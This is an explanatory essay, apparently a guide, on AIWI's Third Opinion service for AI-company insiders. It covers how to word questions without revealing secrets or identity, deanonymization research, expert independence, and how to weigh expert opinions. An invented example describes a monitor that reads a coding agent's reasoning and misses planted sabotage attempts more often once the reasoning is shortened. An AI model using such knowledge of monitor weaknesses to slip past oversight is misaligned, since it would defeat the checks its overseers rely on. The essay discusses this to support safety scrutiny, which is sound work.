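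A missed visit is more serious because AIWI deletes a conversation after 21 days of inactivity, which is exactly how long Tom's experts need. AIWI doesn't specify in its description what counts as activity. If only the insider's messages count, AIWI might delete Tom's case on the day his answers are ready. GlobaLeaks login codes also expire under the system's data retention policy, so Tom might be unable to log back in, and AIWI would then have no way to send him the three experts' opinions.

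This may never happen. If logging in counts as activity, insiders who follow AIWI's advice will stay well within the limit, and a short progress message from the staff might also restart the 21-day count. At the launch, the founders described the 21 days as starting when a case ends, which would remove the problem. But insiders would be safer if AIWI said clearly which rule applies, because someone who takes a two-week holiday without a secure computer needs to know whether the case will still be there.

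A longer limit, though, would give a court or a hacker more time to get hold of the conversation. AIWI could reduce this risk by keeping the short limit for finished cases and pausing it while experts are working. Insiders who wanted their data gone sooner could still ask for deletion.

### Dependence on a small team

In June 2026 AIWI's website listed ten people, including three volunteers and the managing director of the association that hosts the project. Besides Third Opinion, AIWI runs surveys and public campaigns, advises on legislation and maintains its directory of support organisations. Several of the ten work mainly on communications or design.

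Each Third Opinion case needs someone to read the question, hold the call, persuade experts to take part and pass messages between them and the insider. If one or two experienced people are away, a case that already takes weeks could take longer. The technical side looks especially thinly staffed, because Nebl is responsible for both the technology and security, with help from a volunteer. If the server fails while Nebl is away, insiders have no other anonymous way to continue the same conversation.

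A small team helps protect confidentiality because fewer people see the questions. It may also be large enough for normal demand, since Labenz guessed on The Cognitive Revolution that only a few dozen insiders would ever be in a position to seriously consider sounding an alarm. A sudden rush would be harder to handle. After an accident or a round of dismissals, employees at several companies might want advice in the same week, and AIWI would have to recruit experts for all of them, quite possibly from the same small group of researchers.

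## Asking a useful question without revealing a trade secret

Tom's rewritten question asked for criteria that he could apply himself. An expert can give these as a general rule, such as "this is worrying if A and B are true, but ordinary if C is". The insider then checks privately whether A, B and C are true at work, without revealing the facts of the case to anyone outside the company. Similarly, the leaflet in a packet of medicine lists the symptoms that call for a doctor, and the manufacturer doesn't find out which readers have them.

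Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, automated a similar exchange for people who use AI chatbots. A small model on the user's device rewrites each request before it goes to a larger outside model, and the device then combines the reply with the original request. The rewriter should pass on a detail only if the outside model needs it. For example, a peanut allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for computer code. Huang and colleagues call it over-disclosure when the rewriter passes on a sensitive detail that the task doesn't need, and over-removal when it deletes a detail that the task does need.

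Insiders can make both errors. This rewriter may pass on a sensitive detail if the answer depends on it, but an insider has to leave confidential details out even then.

### AIWI's question policy

AIWI asks insiders to leave out of their questions any confidential or personal information and anything that could identify them or their organisation. It suggests they check whether a knowledgeable member of their team who saw the question could tell where it came from. Within these limits, they should be as specific as possible, because a vague question may get generic answers or none.

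Protecting the secret therefore comes before making the question useful. Huang and colleagues trained their rewriter with the same priority, giving it the lowest possible score if it leaked any sensitive detail the question didn't need, however good the rest of the question was.

The team-member test is deliberately strict because a colleague may remember the meeting that prompted the question. But insiders have to guess what their colleagues would recognise, since they can hardly ask them. AIWI's staff can't help much with this guess because they don't know the team.

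AIWI suggests several forms for a question:

- A threshold question, like Tom's, can ask which safeguard would suit a situation, which other factors should affect the choice, or which signs would call for immediate action.
- A benchmark question asks what leading AI labs have done before, or what would count as standard or far below standard.
- An evaluation question asks how worrying a behaviour would be in a given context, and what would make it more or less so.
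- An exclusion accompanies one of the other forms and tells the experts what to ignore or concentrate on.

The evaluation form is the riskiest, because an insider who fills in the behaviour and the context has described the case. The threshold form is safer, especially if the experts name the important factors, because an insider who lists them will tend to list the ones that apply at work.

AIWI's example of a threshold question is about non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticise a company. The question is what form of agreement would be concerning, unusual for the market or possibly illegal, particularly if it is part of an exit agreement and affects vested equity. AIWI's founders took the example from the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit terms. A departing employee could have asked this without naming OpenAI or quoting the contract.

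A lawyer can answer the legal part of the example from published law. It is harder to say whether the terms are unusual, because companies rarely publish their exit agreements. The example also isn't perfectly anonymous. If only one company tied vested equity to silence, anybody who knew this would have recognised the company.

### Three things a question can reveal

A question can give away the secret, the company or the person asking, and a question that protects one may still expose another. Consider these three invented questions:

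- "Does merging repeated steps in a model's reasoning make the model harder to monitor?" Anyone in the field could have asked this, but if the technique is new, a competitor could copy it.
- "Should a company release a model the day after its head of safety resigns?" Both events would be public, so there is no secret to lose, but anyone who follows the news would know the company.
- "My manager took me off the launch review after I asked for more tests. Is that normal?" An outsider learns almost nothing from this, but the manager would recognise the writer immediately.

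Lawyers face a similar problem when they want a colleague's opinion on a client's case. The American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024) says that, without the client's consent, lawyers may not post even a hypothetical question to an email discussion group if a reader could plausibly identify the client or the situation "then or later". The opinion warns that the risk grows with unusual facts, media coverage and small professional communities. It also mentions lawyers with only one client, such as a company's in-house lawyers. Most AI insiders are in a similar position because they have only one employer, so anyone who identifies them also identifies the company.

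The American Bar Association is more lenient when a lawyer consults one chosen colleague. It generally lets the lawyer share anonymised facts if the colleague will keep them confidential and sharing them can't hurt the client. Third Opinion is closer to this than to a mailing list, since it picks a few experts and binds them to confidentiality. But lawyers have their clients' implied permission because the advice helps the client's case, and AI companies have given their staff no comparable permission. The rule is also only guidance for lawyers, and UNC School of Government's *Confidentiality Obligations for Local Government Lawyers Participating in Listservs* explains that such opinions are not enforceable as law.

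### One concern in three drafts

Suppose that Nora, an invented engineer, works at a frontier AI company that uses AI agents to write its own software. A second model, the monitor, reads the agents' written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. Each week Nora plants 40 sabotage attempts and counts how many the monitor misses. The company then starts merging repeated steps in the reasoning to save money, and the monitor gets worse. Her first draft describes all this:

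> I run the weekly monitor tests for Falcon, our in-house coding agent. We now merge repeated steps in its written reasoning, which cuts costs by 40%. Since then the monitor has missed 12 of 40 planted sabotage attempts, up from 2. The release lead says this is fine because customers don't use Falcon. Is that right?

This draft reveals a money-saving technique, the name of a project and Nora's job. It also omits what Falcon can do if the monitor misses something, which the expert would need to know. Nora has made both errors that Huang and colleagues describe.

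In the second draft, Nora takes out the names and her role:

> A lab has shortened its coding agent's written reasoning to save money. The monitor now misses 30% of planted sabotage attempts, up from 5%. The lab uses the agent only in-house. How worrying is this?

Most outsiders couldn't tell which company this was about, but it still reveals that a lab saves money by shortening its agent's reasoning, which the company may well consider a secret. Anyone who has seen Nora's results could also identify the company from the two percentages, and the expert still doesn't know what the agent can do.

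The third draft asks for the rule instead of a verdict:

> Some companies use AI agents to write their own software, and a second model to monitor the agents for sabotage. How reliable should this monitor be? What else determines whether a given rate of missed sabotage attempts is acceptable? What should make a company restrict its agents immediately? Please ignore agents sold to customers.

Nora has deleted the mention of the shortened reasoning, because it explains why the monitor got worse but isn't needed to judge how bad the misses are. She now asks the expert to supply the miss rate instead of stating it herself. The missing information about the agent's powers is no longer a problem, because the expert can name it as one of the deciding facts.

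The third draft leaves out the shortened reasoning. An expert who knew about it might have warned Nora that it could hide other problems too. She could ask separately whether shorter reasoning makes models harder to monitor, a question researchers discuss openly. But anyone who saw both questions and knew they came from the same person could reconstruct much of the second draft.

### Applying the answer in private

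Suppose the expert replies that the two most important facts are whether the monitor misses more than 10% of planted attempts and whether the agents can change important systems without a person's approval. The reply then covers the four combinations of answers. The 10% limit is made up for this example.

| Planted attempts missed | Agents can change important systems without approval | Expert's advice |
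|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | No | Ordinary; keep testing |
| 10% or less | Yes | Acceptable for now, but add a second safeguard |
| More than 10% | No | Repair the monitor soon |
| More than 10% | Yes | Serious; restrict the agents until the monitor works |

Nora knows that the monitor misses 30%. If Falcon can change the company's training software without approval, the last row applies, and the release lead's argument about customers is irrelevant. The expert, who wrote all four rows, never learns which one Nora needed.

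If Nora doesn't know what Falcon may change, she can use the table to see what to find out, and she can probably ask a colleague about it without mentioning her concern. Labenz didn't have a table like this when he tested GPT-4, and he had to guess what OpenAI's silence meant.

The last step can still be difficult when the facts are close to the limit. If the monitor missed 12 of 40 planted attempts, its true miss rate is probably between 18% and 45% (the 95% confidence interval), well above 10%. If it missed 5, the range would be about 5% to 26%, and Nora couldn't tell which row applied. She could then ask in a follow-up how many planted attempts a company needs for a reliable estimate, a textbook question that reveals very little.

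Conditional answers also get long quickly. Two yes-or-no facts produce four cases, but five produce 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, and hardly any expert will write advice for each. The expert will probably cover the most common cases and may leave out the insider's. Nora could shorten the list by saying which facts are true at her company, but that would again reveal the case, one fact at a time.

### How detail shrinks the candidate set

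The candidate set is everyone who could have asked a question, as far as a reader can tell. Each detail in the question rules some people out. Information theory measures this in bits, and one bit halves the number of people left:

bits given away = log<sub>2</sub>(people before ÷ people after)

If 3,000 people could have asked a question and a detail leaves only 20, the detail gives away log<sub>2</sub>(3,000 ÷ 20), or about 7.2 bits. Singling out one person among 3,000 takes about 11.6 bits, so a reader would need only another 4.3. The starting figure roughly fits Koch's estimate of a few thousand core insiders, but all the numbers here are illustrative, including those for Nora's drafts:

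| What the reader learns about the asker | People left | Bits given away so far |
|---|---|---|
| Works on frontier AI | 3,000 | 0 |
| Is concerned with monitoring in-house agents | 300 | 3.3 |
| Knows of a lab that shortens reasoning to save money | 60 | 5.6 |
| Has seen the miss rate rise from 5% to 30% | 20 | 7.2 |
| Runs the tests | 1 | 11.6 |

Only Nora could have written the first draft, but 20 people could have written the second and 300 the third. No fixed number is safe, but a company could interview 20 employees in a few days. Interviewing 300 people, some of them at other companies, would be much harder.

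#### Why details combine

No single detail in the second draft would identify Nora. But if two unrelated details are each true of one person in ten, only 30 of the 3,000 people match both, and a third such detail reduces that to three.

Bits from related details can't simply be added together. As the digital rights group EFF points out, someone who knows your birthday learns nothing more from your star sign. Likewise, if a reader knows that Nora runs the tests, learning that she has seen the results doesn't help identify her. But two common details can also be rare in combination. Many insiders may work on monitoring and many may work in London, yet a company's London office may have just one monitoring specialist. Adding the bits therefore gives the right total only if each new detail is measured among the people who fit all the earlier ones.

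Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much easier people are to identify as such details accumulate. They split the film comments of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two anonymous profiles and had language models match the pairs. With the system set so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, it matched 3.1% of the users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. These percentages don't apply to a question sent to Third Opinion, which contains far less text than the profiles. But insiders are also a smaller group to search, which makes the person asking easier to identify.

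Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied interviews in which scientists described their own technical work, which is closer to what an insider might do when asking a question. Anthropic had removed some identifying details before publishing the interviews, but Li still matched 6 of 24 to particular publications. In several cases, the scientist revealed enough for a match only after the interviewer asked follow-up questions. Well-meaning experts who advise insiders may ask such questions too, so an insider should consider the details revealed in the whole conversation, not just those in the latest message.

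#### What an employer can look up

An expert who reads the second draft can only guess how many people have seen the test results, but Nora's employer could look up their names. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team gives the text of news articles to a model with access to internal documents and staff messages. The model finds files or channels containing the same information and lists who could open them. The report relies on one unnamed source, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. AIWI doesn't publish the questions sent to Third Opinion, so an employer would first have to obtain one, which could happen through a court order or a careless expert.

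Some people on such a list are more suspect than others. Suppose 20 people remain, and the employer thinks there is a 50% chance that it was Nora because she complained last month. The employer then needs only one more bit of information to identify her, but would need 4.3 bits to identify someone with an average, 1 in 20 chance. An insider who has already objected internally should therefore ask a more general question than a colleague who has kept quiet.

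#### Writing style

An employer may also have years of an insider's messages to compare with the wording of a question. AIWI advises insiders to reword their questions with an open-source language model running on their own computer, which disguises their writing style without sending the text to anyone.

*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of rewording on short Google reviews by nine people. A program for identifying the writers scored 76.8 out of 100 on the original reviews, but only 29.4 after a small open model had paraphrased them. The score fell to 20.8 when the model also had a description of each writer's habits to avoid. A program retrained on reworded reviews did better, at about 35. Khan and colleagues suspect that such programs also use what a text is about. Rewording would therefore help disguise Nora's style, but wouldn't help with the two percentages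 in her second draft.

### When a later disclosure points back to the question

A question that seems safe when the insider sends it may identify her later, if the same details become public. Suppose Nora sends the second draft and eventually goes to a newspaper, which reports that a company's monitor went from missing 5% of sabotage attempts to missing 30%. The experts would recognise the figures and know which company she had asked about. If the company obtained the question, it would also know that its critic had probably consulted outsiders months earlier.

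This can happen even if Nora never discloses anything. Her company might publish a paper on merging reasoning steps, with a list of authors. Li warns of the same effect with the scientists' interviews, because some described work that was not yet published. In one case, Li couldn't find the project but found papers by a very similar group of authors, and thought identification would be likely once the work came out.

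A gap in time alone does little to stop someone from linking a person's writings. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart, their system correctly matched about a third of the users, and 99% of the matches it proposed were right. But it had hundreds of comments to compare, and a single question would give it much less information.

Nora's third draft would be hard to connect with the newspaper story because it contains no figures and describes a common arrangement. An insider who thinks they may disclose something later can save the exact numbers for a lawyer and avoid repeating the question's wording in the disclosure. Sometimes an insider wants the two to be connected, and AIWI offers to introduce the experts to the insider's legal advisers later, where the law permits it.

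### Vague questions and generic answers

Asking how well AI agents should be monitored would be even safer for Nora, but almost any expert would reply that it depends on the agents, which she already knew.

Medicine offers some evidence on advice from experts who haven't seen the case. Hospital doctors often ask a colleague for a quick opinion on a patient the colleague hasn't met. *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013) compared these opinions with a different doctor's full consultation on the same patient. The Health Care Blog's *A call for a new model for generalist specialist information exchange* (2013) summarises the results for 47 patients. In about half the cases, the colleague had received incomplete or inaccurate information, and in 60% the two doctors' advice differed. Two doctors may also disagree when both have examined the patient, so missing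 information can't explain all of the disagreement.

Even a clear question may lack important facts. *A web-based telemedicine system for low-resource settings 13 years on* surveyed specialists who give remote advice to doctors through a charity. In 108 replies, specialists called the doctor's question clear 92% of the time, but 30% of the time they said the information supplied was inadequate, most often because clinical details were missing. Just under half of the specialists expected their advice to improve the patient's treatment.

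These doctors presumably left out most of the information by accident, whereas insiders do so deliberately and can tell the expert that they are. The expert can then answer conditionally, which should reduce the harm from any gap that one of them has noticed. But the answer can't include a condition that neither of them thought of. An expert who could see Nora's data might notice something she hadn't thought to check, such as that the monitor misses only one kind of sabotage and that this kind is the most dangerous.

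### Concerns that contain the secret

In Nora's case the secret was the cause of the problem, and the expert didn't need to know it. Withholding the secret doesn't always work. If merging reasoning steps had produced a kind of failure that nobody outside the company had ever seen, an expert would have to know about the technique to judge the danger. Labenz had this difficulty with GPT-4, whose leap in ability was both the secret and the reason for his concern.

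An insider in this position can still ask about procedures, such as what a company should test before using a training method that no outsider has studied. The answer may show that the company has been careless, though it won't show whether the method is dangerous. The insider may also be able to ask about a published case with similar features, if one exists. Otherwise the insider probably needs to speak confidentially with a lawyer before telling an expert more.

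The method is therefore weakest for new kinds of danger, which also have the fewest established rules to consult. But many of the topics AIWI lists are more familiar, such as inaccurate public claims, slow responses to incidents, or safety commitments that a company has stopped keeping. An insider can usually ask about these without mentioning any technology.

### Topics that give the asker away

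Sometimes a question's subject is revealing even if the question contains no facts. The American Bar Association imagines a lawyer who asks only whether the police need a warrant to search a rubbish bin outside a house. A reader who knows the lawyer's clients may infer that the police found evidence in one client's bin and that the lawyer is looking for a way to exclude it.

Experts consulted through Third Opinion don't know who is asking, but they do know that the question probably comes from one of a few companies. If only one of these is rumoured to be working on a certain technology, a question about that technology's risks points to that company. The timing can also point to a company if the question arrives a week after a well-known incident. Excluding topics may add to the problem, since a request to ignore everything except sabotage shows what the insider is worried about.

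Nora could hide her topic by asking about in-house agents in general and using only the part of the answer about monitoring. The experts would have to write more, and they might say less about monitoring. She could also wait until the incident is no longer in the news, but only if the danger isn't urgent.

### Comparisons with other companies

AIWI warns that answers to benchmark questions will use only public information. This suits Tom's question about publishing evals, because anything other labs have published is public. It is much less useful for Nora's concern, because companies may describe how they monitor their in-house agents, but outsiders can rarely check whether they do what they describe or how often their monitors fail.

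The comparison is also likely to be unfair to Nora's employer. She sees its failures from the inside and knows its competitors mainly from what they choose to publish, so her company may look worse than average when it isn't. If an expert finds no published miss rates, Nora can't tell whether 30% is unusual. A threshold question is better for practices that companies don't disclose, because an expert can work out how reliable a monitor needs to be without knowing how reliable other companies' monitors are.

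## Who the advisers are and how far to trust their opinions

The answer an insider gets depends on who reads the question. AIWI describes its advisers as independent experts, such as independent researchers, academics, lawyers, and staff of research institutes or think tanks. Tom's question about publishing evals would suit someone who follows what AI companies publish. Nora's would suit a researcher who tests monitors. A question about exit agreements needs a lawyer.

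### How AIWI chooses its experts

Koch said on The Cognitive Revolution that insiders can suggest experts, as Tom did, so they don't have to rely on AIWI knowing their field better than they do. But worried insiders may suggest the researchers whose papers worried them. They would probably learn more by also suggesting someone they expect to disagree with.

AIWI expects experts to take part because they care about responsible AI and want their research to matter. Its description of the service doesn't mention paying them. Unpaid experts have little reason to tell AIWI what it wants to hear, but those who volunteer probably take the risks of AI more seriously than the average researcher.

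Experts also learn what worries people inside the companies. After reading Nora's question, an expert might guess that somebody in the industry doubts the monitoring of in-house agents, and decide to study that next. AIWI presents this to insiders as a way to point independent research towards practitioners' concerns. The confidentiality terms require experts to keep the source hidden, but this is difficult if the topic is unusual, because an employer may wonder how an outsider came to think of it. The terms are also hard to enforce, because if a question leaked, AIWI might never find out which of three experts had passed it on.

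The rule against advising anyone to break a contract limits what experts can say. An expert may tell Nora that her monitor's failures are serious and that whoever controls the agents should know about them. But if her contract forbids her to share the test results, the expert may not suggest sending them to a journalist. Experts don't know what she has signed, so they should usually judge the problem and leave advice about the next step to a lawyer. This may disappoint insiders who mainly want to know what to do.

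### What counts as independent

AIWI considers experts independent if they are "not employed or in any meaningful way involved" at an organisation related to the insider's. An employee of the same company clearly fails this test. A professor whose former student works there, or a former employee who still owns shares, is harder to classify. AIWI doesn't define meaningful involvement, so its staff presumably decide case by case.

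AIWI may also have to choose experts without knowing which company the insider works for. It asks only for the type of organisation, and says it asks so that it can find independent experts. If Nora answers "a frontier AI company", AIWI can't tell whether a consultant to Google DeepMind is working for her employer. To be safe, it would have to exclude everyone with ties to any frontier company, including many of the people who know most. It could ask Nora for the company's name, but she is trying not to reveal it.

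Nora could do this check herself by asking AIWI to describe each candidate's ties to all the leading companies, then rejecting anyone with ties to hers. If she also rejected a candidate with ties to a different company, her choices wouldn't reveal her employer. She might not need the candidates' names, although in a small field someone's ties may be enough to identify them.

The independence test also helps keep the insider anonymous. An expert with close friends at the company is more likely to recognise the situation behind a question, and might mention it to one of them without meaning any harm.

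### Ties between experts and AI companies

Few people understand frontier AI well enough to judge a difficult concern, and many of them have some connection to the companies and change jobs often. Before joining OpenAI, for example, Balesni and Wang might well have qualified as independent experts for a question from one of its employees. An expert who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to condemn it, and AIWI can't look up which experts have such hopes.

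Former employees know how a company works but may still own its shares or be obliged to keep quiet about it. Some advise insiders directly, and in *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, Stein-Perlman offered to introduce insiders to them.

#### Funding

Some organisations publish rules about whose money they take. AI Now, a policy research institute, accepts no corporate donations, including from the technology industry. The safety research non-profit FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropic funding to stay independent. AIWI can check statements like these, but they don't prove that an adviser is independent, because philanthropists can also invest in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Even without a contract with an AI company, a researcher funded by such a donor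 may feel awkward about criticising one that the donor partly owns.

#### Access to models

Organisations that test models before release need the companies' permission. Koch said on The Cognitive Revolution that these evaluators are independent, but that OpenAI can refuse them access in future. In 2022, Labenz understood OpenAI to be threatening METR's access because of its work with him.

The same access makes evaluators better advisers. In August 2025, Labenz praised METR for combining its own tests of OpenAI's newest model with information from OpenAI, which allowed firmer conclusions than the tests alone. Evaluators had also begun to see the models' written reasoning. Experts with such access may have to keep what they learned confidential, but it will still inform their judgement. Experts without it can speak more freely but have to rely on what companies publish.

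Such ties may become more common. In late September 2026, OpenAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. According to Koch and two co-authors, one of the accord's four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. If companies keep this promise, more outside experts will depend on them for work.

#### Friendships

Friendships are harder to trace than money. Buck of Redwood Research, for example, often talks to researchers at the companies, which probably helps him judge an insider's concern. But he might also find it harder to call a team reckless if he knows and likes its members. An expert could declare such friendships to AIWI, but AIWI would be unlikely to discover them otherwise.

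### Experts with strong views on AI risk

An expert can have no ties to any company and still be far from neutral. AI Now, for example, takes no industry money and says it aims to hold the industry accountable. OAISIS promised "unbiased assessments" when it launched Third Opinion, but the test of independence covers only an expert's connections, not their opinions.

These opinions differ widely. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a general slowdown in AI development, while Chinese authorities, the US president and the head of the chip maker Nvidia dismissed safety fears as scaremongering. Two honest experts might therefore agree on every fact in Nora's question and still disagree about the answer. An expert who thinks AI agents could soon escape human control would see a monitor that misses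 30% of sabotage attempts as an emergency, while the other might see it as an ordinary engineering fault.

AIWI's leaders have views too. After OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Koch and two co-authors wrote in Fortune that OpenAI policed its safety staff but not its own behaviour, and that its "actions keep contradicting its words". One co-author, Amber Scorah, co-founded Psst, a legal support organisation. AIWI's directory entry *Psst* describes the organisation as ready to draw on Third Opinion's experts in AI cases.

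The criticism may be justified, and it doesn't show that AIWI picks experts unfairly. AIWI denies being an enemy of AI companies and says it supports those that act honestly and responsibly. It also believes that, under current incentives, only exceptional leaders can resist the short-term benefits of skipping safety work. An OpenAI employee who receives a worrying answer might reasonably ask whether AIWI chose an expert who shares its outlook.

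### What outsiders can't check

AIWI doesn't publish a list of its experts, to protect their privacy. Since it recruits experts for each question, such a list would mostly name people who had already answered one. A company could use the list to decide which experts to stop working with, or search its employees' phones for contact with anyone on it.

AIWI can check an expert's employer, publications and declared funding. It can also ask about shares, consulting work and job applications, though it has to trust the answers. Insiders who learn an expert's name can check some of this themselves, and they may know about friendships that AIWI doesn't. If the expert stays anonymous, insiders have to rely on what AIWI tells them.

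Outsiders can't tell how many experts have answered questions, how many once worked for AI companies, or whether AIWI has ever rejected an expert because of a conflict of interest. On its home page, AIWI thanks some members of its wider network by name, including Labenz and the former OpenAI engineer William Saunders, but doesn't say whether any of them answer questions. Its about page lists its team and host organisation but no donors. AIWI does say that Third Opinion has no association with any AI company, government or other organisation that would create a conflict of interest.

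AIWI could make this easier to believe without naming anyone. It could publish its rules on conflicts of interest and say what share of its experts have worked for a frontier company in the past five years. It could also let a trusted outsider inspect a sample of its choices. With only a handful of experts, though, even that share might reveal who some of them are.

### What one opinion is worth

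An expert's opinion should change an insider's mind only as far as the expert can tell serious concerns from harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 insiders each have a concern and that 200 of these concerns are serious, so each has a 20% chance of being serious before an expert gives an opinion. If experts call 80% of the serious concerns and 30% of the harmless ones "worrying", they will say it about 160 serious concerns and 240 harmless ones. An insider who hears it should then put the chance that their concern is serious at 160 ÷ 400, or 40%.

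The table also shows the results with two experts who make their mistakes independently:

| Opinion | Serious concerns | Harmless concerns | Chance that the concern is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert: "worrying" | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| One expert: "not worrying" | 40 | 560 | 7% |
| Two experts: both "worrying" | 128 | 72 | 64% |
| Two experts: one of each | 64 | 336 | 16% |
| Two experts: both "not worrying" | 8 | 392 | 2% |

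Even after a fairly good expert calls a concern "worrying", it is more likely to be harmless than serious, because there were four times as many harmless concerns as serious ones to begin with. The expert's answer doubles the chance that the concern is serious. That may justify asking a second expert or raising the matter with a manager, but it's weak support for going to a newspaper.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. One "worrying" opinion would raise a 5% chance to only 12%, but a 50% chance to 73%. Insiders have to supply the starting figure themselves, although many of them doubt their own judgement of risks.

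All of these numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how accurate the experts are. AIWI would have trouble measuring this because it deletes finished cases and insiders don't have to report what happened later. It could test its experts by occasionally sending them a question based on a past case with a known outcome, but this wouldn't test whether insiders apply an expert's rule correctly.

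#### Allowing for an expert's views

Experts with strong views can be useful if the insider knows what the views are. Imagine an alarmed expert who calls 95% of serious concerns worrying, but also 70% of harmless ones. A relaxed expert calls only 30% of serious concerns worrying and 5% of harmless ones. Starting from 20% again, their answers would have these effects:

| Who answers | Chance after "worrying" | Chance after "not worrying" |
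|---|---|---|
| The alarmed expert | 25% | 4% |
| The relaxed expert | 60% | 16% |
| One of the two, but the insider doesn't know which | 29% | 13% |

The alarmed expert warns about almost everything, so their warnings mean little, but the insider can be fairly reassured if even this expert isn't worried. The insider should take a warning from the relaxed expert very seriously, but give almost no weight to that expert's reassurance.

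If the insider doesn't know which of them replied, neither answer moves the chance far from 20%, which is a good reason to ask for an expert's name. An expert who prefers to stay anonymous could describe their general view of AI risk, or say how often they expect to find a company's practice worrying. The reasons behind an answer also help, because an insider can judge an argument without knowing who made it.

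### When experts make the same mistake

Two experts who both say "worrying" raise the chance to 64% only if their mistakes are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the concern was serious, learning one expert's answer wouldn't help you predict the other's. Experts on frontier AI will rarely meet this condition, because they read the same papers and company reports. If a company has published a misleading account of its safety tests, that account will mislead both of them.

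If the second expert always repeats the first one's answer, their agreement leaves the chance that the concern is serious at 40%. In a more realistic case, the experts rely on the same source and give the same answer half of the time, and judge independently otherwise. Both would then say "worrying" about 144 of the 200 serious concerns and 156 of the 800 harmless ones. That would raise the chance to 48%, a gain of 8 percentage points instead of the 24 from a fully independent second opinion.

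Experts consulted through Third Opinion also all see the same version of the question, which the insider and AIWI's staff agreed on. If it leaves out an important fact, every expert may make the same mistake, and consulting more experts wouldn't help much.

Insiders can reduce this problem by choosing experts with different backgrounds. Nora might ask one researcher who studies AI monitors and one engineer who has worked on safety systems for aircraft or power stations. The engineer would know less about AI but wouldn't have picked up the AI field's habits and assumptions. She could also ask each expert what their answer is based on. If both cite the same company report, she should count their answers as little more than one opinion.

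### The Delphi round

AIWI's founders offered a Delphi round at the launch. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed this method around 1950 so that experts could learn from each other without a meeting, where the most senior or most talkative person might dominate. The experts first answer separately. An organiser then sends everyone all the answers, ideally with reasons but without names, and the experts can revise their own. The organiser can repeat this until the answers stop changing much.

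Suppose Nora asks three experts what share of sabotage attempts a monitor can be allowed to miss, and they answer at most 5%, 10% and 30%. The expert who said 5% explains that an agent may try more than once. Even if the monitor misses only 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of seven gets through is 1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 52%. The expert who said 30% hadn't thought of this and lowers the answer to 10%. Nora now has better advice and knows why the number of attempts matters.

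Experts may also change their answers just because they are outnumbered. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early test in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last ones from 167 to 360. Nobody could check the true number, so the later estimates may not have been more accurate, even though they were closer together.

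*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed later studies that compared Delphi answers with checkable facts. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of answers from people working alone. They were less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured ways of combining opinions.

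*An evaluation of Delphi* (Woudenberg, 1991), an earlier and much more critical review, found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods and concluded that the experts came to agree mainly because of pressure to conform. Many of the experiments also used students and general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, so they are limited evidence about specialists who have to say what a responsible AI company should do.

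Delphi therefore seems worth trying when experts disagree and the insider has time, but a small panel weakens it. Rowe and Wright later recommended five to 20 experts, and Tom had only three. In a group of three, an expert who disagrees with the other two has no ally. In a small field, experts might also recognise each other's arguments even without names.

Once experts have read each other's answers, their opinions are no longer independent. If two of them say "worrying" only after a Delphi round, Nora can't use the 64% in the table. She should ask AIWI for both the original and revised answers, and look at the reasons for any change.

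### When reassurance is wrong

In the example with one expert, 40 of the 200 insiders with serious concerns are told that their concern is "not worrying". Some of them would have spoken up if they had not asked for advice. A service meant to help insiders raise concerns could therefore stop some valid ones from being raised.

How much this matters depends on what insiders would do without advice. Suppose a quarter of them would speak up, whether or not their concern was serious. They would raise 50 serious concerns and 200 harmless ones. If everyone instead followed the expert's opinion, they would raise 160 serious concerns and 240 harmless ones. Wrong reassurance would silence 10 people who would otherwise have raised a serious concern, but correct warnings would persuade 120 others to raise one.

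Under these assumptions, advice would reduce the number of serious concerns raised only if more than 80% of insiders would have spoken up without it. But fear might keep many people quiet even after a warning. If only half of those who heard "worrying" spoke up, the threshold would fall to 40%. Nobody knows what share would speak up without advice. The risks described earlier suggest that many unsure insiders stay silent, in which case advice probably does more good than harm.

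This calculation counts all serious concerns equally, though some are far more dangerous than others. Experts judge a question partly by comparing it with cases they know, so they are probably most likely to miss a danger that is completely new. A few wrong reassurances about such dangers could outweigh many correct answers about routine concerns.

AIWI replies that insiders decide for themselves and that the service doesn't push them towards disclosure. Nothing suggests that it pushes them away from disclosure either, but it does hope they will be reassured. Its home page says of the experts' answers, "Hopefully your concerns are alleviated at this stage." On The Cognitive Revolution, Koch said that if an insider concluded there was nothing to worry about, this would be "even better for all of us". Anyone would prefer a danger not to be real, but an insider who reads or hears this before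 asking may come to see reassurance as the normal outcome.

The reply also addresses a different objection by showing that AIWI respects insiders' freedom to choose. But people who ask an expert do so because they don't trust their own judgement, so they are likely to follow a wrong answer even if nobody pressures them. AIWI's general warning that experts can be wrong doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt.

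Experts could help more by saying when their reassurance would stop being valid. Instead of just answering "not worrying", they might tell Nora that her company's monitoring is acceptable as long as a person approves every important change the agents make. She would then know to reconsider her concern if the company dropped that approval. They could also date the answer, because a lapse that is tolerable with today's models may be dangerous with later ones.

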